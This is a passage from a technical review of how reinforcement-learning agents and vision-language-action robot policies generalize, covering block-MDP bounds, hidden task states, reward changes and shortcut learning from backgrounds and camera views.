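A little variation in the training levels can resolve the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was always near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the region where the goal could appear before agents stopped using the corner as a substitute for the goal.

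In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training data did not show whether colour or shape mattered. An encoder trained to ignore colour might have led them to the line, but only because its designer had decided that colour was irrelevant.

### Unseen appearances may share nothing with the old ones

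A new room may share no images with the training rooms, even if those rooms vary. Zhang and colleagues note in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that generalization can become arbitrarily hard when the environments' emission functions, which map states to images, produce separate sets of images.

An encoder that outputs the robot's place correctly in the red and blue rooms will output L for some images it has never seen and R for others. In a third room, the camera could produce only unseen images that the encoder maps to L when the robot is at R, and only ones it maps to R when the robot is at L. This room satisfies the block condition, because each image still comes from only one hidden state, but the encoder is wrong every time. A robot that starts at R would collect one reward, switch to L and stay there, for a return of 1 instead of 10. A robot that starts at L would collect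 nothing. A camera mounted upside down could have roughly this effect. Such a room can be constructed for any encoder that outputs both places on unseen images, so no objective can guarantee success in every room that the model allows.

This also limits a bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for values computed in a learned model. For any image x and action a,

|Q^π(x,a) − Q̂^π(φ(x),a)| ≤ (J_R + γLJ_D)/(1 − γ)

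where Q̂ is the value in the learned model, J_R and J_D are the largest errors of its reward and dynamics predictions, and L limits how sharply the value can change between nearby representations. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors depend on the total number of samples from all training environments, not on the number of environments. This is reasonable for new images of familiar rooms. But J_R and J_D are the largest errors over all images, and a million pictures of red and blue walls place no limit on the error in front of a green one.

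Generalization requires the environments to have something in common. Zhang and colleagues focus on observations that join the task state to separate noise, so the task-state part means the same in every environment. Images have a similar structure if the robot looks the same in front of every wall. An encoder that uses only the robot's pixels will work with a new wall, but one that treats each wall as a separate case may fit the training data equally well.

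Song and colleagues tested how easily networks memorise individual levels. They removed the part of the observation that all levels share, so an agent could succeed only by memorising the levels. On one control problem, a small standard network memorised 30 levels but not 50. A network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, memorised 2 but not 5, and a deeper version could not memorise even 2, although it had the most parameters. When the shared part was present, the networks that had memorised fewer levels generalised better, and the deeper residual network generalised best. This suggests that a network with little ability to memorise appearances has to rely on what the levels share, although three networks are a small sample.

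### When the image hides the task state

A curtain in front of the robot violates the block condition, and so does a camera whose resolution is too low to show a thin pole. Camera movement can also violate it. If the wall behind the robot is plain and the camera turns right, a robot at R can appear in the image where a robot at L appeared before.

In the appendix to *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting error. For any fixed policy, the average error of the value estimates is at least

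δ (H(V|X) − 1) / log₂ N

where N is the number of distinct values that states can have, δ is the smallest difference between two of them, and H(V|X) is the uncertainty about the value, in bits, that remains after seeing the image. The proof, which they only sketch, uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates remaining uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess. The bound applies to every encoder, because no encoder can recover information that the image does not contain.

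Suppose a curtain hides a robot that is equally likely to be at any of eight places, whose values are 1 apart. The remaining uncertainty is 3 bits, so the bound is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67, but the best possible estimate is wrong by 2 on average. With only two places, the uncertainty is at most 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero. But if the two places are equally likely and their optimal values are 10 and 9, any estimate of the hidden robot's optimal value is wrong by at least 0.5 on average.

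Memory can recover some of the missing information. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang et al.) stacks successive frames and treats the stack as the full state. A stack can show velocity, but not the position of something that disappeared before its first frame. The paper leaves longer memory to future work.

The recurrent encoder of Freed and colleagues can look back further, because their bisimulation relation groups whole histories of images and actions.

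If the robot was visible at L before the curtain closed and has switched once since, it must be at R. Memory is less useful when actions can fail unseen. If each switch fails with probability 10%, the chance that the robot is where its actions imply after k switches is

(1 + 0.8^k)/2

which is 90% after one switch and 66% after five. And if the curtain was closed from the start, the history of images and actions contains nothing about the place. A single reward would reveal it, but the histories of Freed and colleagues do not include past rewards.

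Distractors are also harder to separate from the task when the agent uses memory. A curtain that opens and closes by itself affects neither the robot nor the reward, but it determines whether the next image will show where the robot is. If the robot's position is uncertain, two histories that differ only in the curtain can have different probabilities of leading to the same group of equivalent histories. The coarsest bisimulation relation on histories may therefore have to distinguish them.

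### When the reward changes

Whether something is a distractor depends on the reward. According to Theorem 4 of *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, an encoder matching the bisimulation metric contains information about all the causal ancestors of the original reward. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to support their claim about transfer to rewards with no new causal ancestors.

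The proof has two steps. Changing a variable that is not an ancestor alters no present or future reward, so the distance between the two states is zero. Changing an ancestor can alter a reward, and then the distance is positive. The second step shows only that some changes to an ancestor produce a positive distance, so the dial whose settings 2 and −2 earn equal rewards is a counterexample to the claim about transfer.

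An encoder trained on walking was also useful for standing and running, but that was only a limited test of this claim. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained new SAC agents on each task, with moving circles in the background and 10 seeds. All three rewards depend on the walker's posture, and running differs from walking mainly in the required speed, so the experiment did not test a reward with a new causal ancestor.

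Picking up objects would test whether an encoder trained on a walking reward can be reused for another task. If a ball on the floor never affects the walking reward, two images that differ only in whether the ball is on the left or the right have distance zero under the metric. An encoder that matches the metric gives them the same representation, so a policy that uses the frozen encoder has to reach in the same direction in both cases. Further training of the policy cannot help, because the ball's position is missing from its input.

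The two-place robot can lose return if a new task depends on the wall's colour, which was previously a distractor. Suppose the new task gives a reward of 1 for each step at R when the wall is red, or at L when the wall is blue. Starting places and colours are equally likely and independent. A policy that receives the place but not the colour earns ½ per step on average, for a return of 5. A policy that receives both earns 10 or 9, depending on the starting place, for an average of 9.5.

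Fine-tuning the encoder on the new reward can restore the missing information but requires more training. Inverse models do not depend on the reward, but they may discard information about goals that the agent cannot move. Training on many rewards at once keeps every variable that causally affects any of the rewards, so the encoder retains more detail than any single task needs.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts in large robot policies

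When a robot follows written instructions, the visual details that matter can change with each instruction. The colour of a cup matters if the instruction is to pick up the green cup, but not if it is to move the only cup to the left. Vision-language-action models, which learn such tasks, usually start from a network pretrained on images and text.

Recent models perform much better with new backgrounds. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests them on simulated manipulation tasks after changing one of seven factors, such as the background texture or the camera position. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants, and its official protocol allows training only on the original demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the first two rows from *LIBERO-Plus* and the third from *ΔWAM* (2026).

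| Policy | Background | Lighting | Camera | Object layout | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 34.8 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 88.7 | 56.4 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| ΔWAM | 94.1 | 86.8 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 87.8 |

Camera changes and rearranged objects remain difficult. Another model, π0.5, scored 2.1 points less than ΔWAM overall but did even better on new backgrounds.

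The new backgrounds in these tests have no link to any task. Gerigk and colleagues instead tested backgrounds that conflicted with the instruction. In their simulated task, a two-armed robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right. All 200 demonstrations of the left task had a brown background, and all 200 of the right task had a white one. After training, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of trials with familiar combinations. When the backgrounds were swapped, it always attempted the task that had been paired with the background in training, and never completed the instructed one. Good scores on new textures therefore do not show that a model will ignore a background that its training data linked to a task. However, the data covered only two tasks, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

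SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never followed the swapped background, but it completed only 5% of these trials. Gerigk and colleagues traced the difference to the models' layers. Visual information pushes the internal representation towards the wrong task in early layers, and in the more robust models the instruction corrects this in later layers.

Task scrubbing, an adversarial method, gave mixed results for π0.5. It raised success with swapped backgrounds from 0 to 39%, but the model still followed the background in another 39% of trials. Success with familiar combinations fell to 57%. In the viewpoint experiments, simple classifiers could still identify the task from the visual features after scrubbing, so a policy can stop relying on a cue that its encoder still represents.

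In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with camera views. When they swapped the views of two groups of tasks, an ordinary policy never succeeded, and its shortcut score, for performing the task associated with the view, was 0.73. Their method trains an encoder to give the same output for visually altered versions of a recording, and trains the policy to predict that output for future frames. It raised the success rate to 0.58 and reduced the shortcut score to 0.05. However, its success rate on the new backgrounds of LIBERO-Plus was 70.0%, well below OpenVLA-OFT's.

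Shortcuts can also involve words and object positions. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" could trigger a memorised downward movement even after the experimenters moved the red object to the top. In other cases, the policy grasped the top object regardless of the instruction.

### What more varied data does

A larger dataset does not help if its parts remain separate. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Its sub-datasets look different from each other, and each contains little variety. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

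Xing and colleagues measure the link between tasks u and irrelevant features v, such as the viewpoint, by their mutual information, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and in which the two are independent, it is

4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to ⅓. But the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, so a policy can still use it to rule out half of the tasks.

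Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens this link. The link can remain even when both sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints, although a further bound by Xing and colleagues implies that it disappears. Suppose 90% of one sub-dataset shows task 1 and 90% uses viewpoint 1, independently of the task, while the other has the same proportions for task 2 and viewpoint 2. Both contain every combination, yet guessing the task from the viewpoint is still right 82% of the time.

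Xing and colleagues tested the value of overlap on a real robot. They fine-tuned the model π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, the success rate was 20% and the shortcut score was 0.6. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and reduced the shortcut score to 0. Artificially generated images from the other viewpoint also helped, raising success to 55% and reducing the score to 0.15. However, variety helps only if it breaks the link between viewpoint and task. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced another model's success to zero when each task had its own viewpoint.

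Showing the same situation from several cameras breaks this link directly, much as the matched images of Han and colleagues do. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared four ways of training a policy to handle the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Original camera | Changed cameras |
|---|---|---|
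| Original camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixed camera data | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| The same states from pairs of cameras | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| The same pairs, with a loss for inconsistent actions | 94.2 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. The additional loss contributed 7.4 points on changed cameras and relied on pairs of images already known to show the same state.
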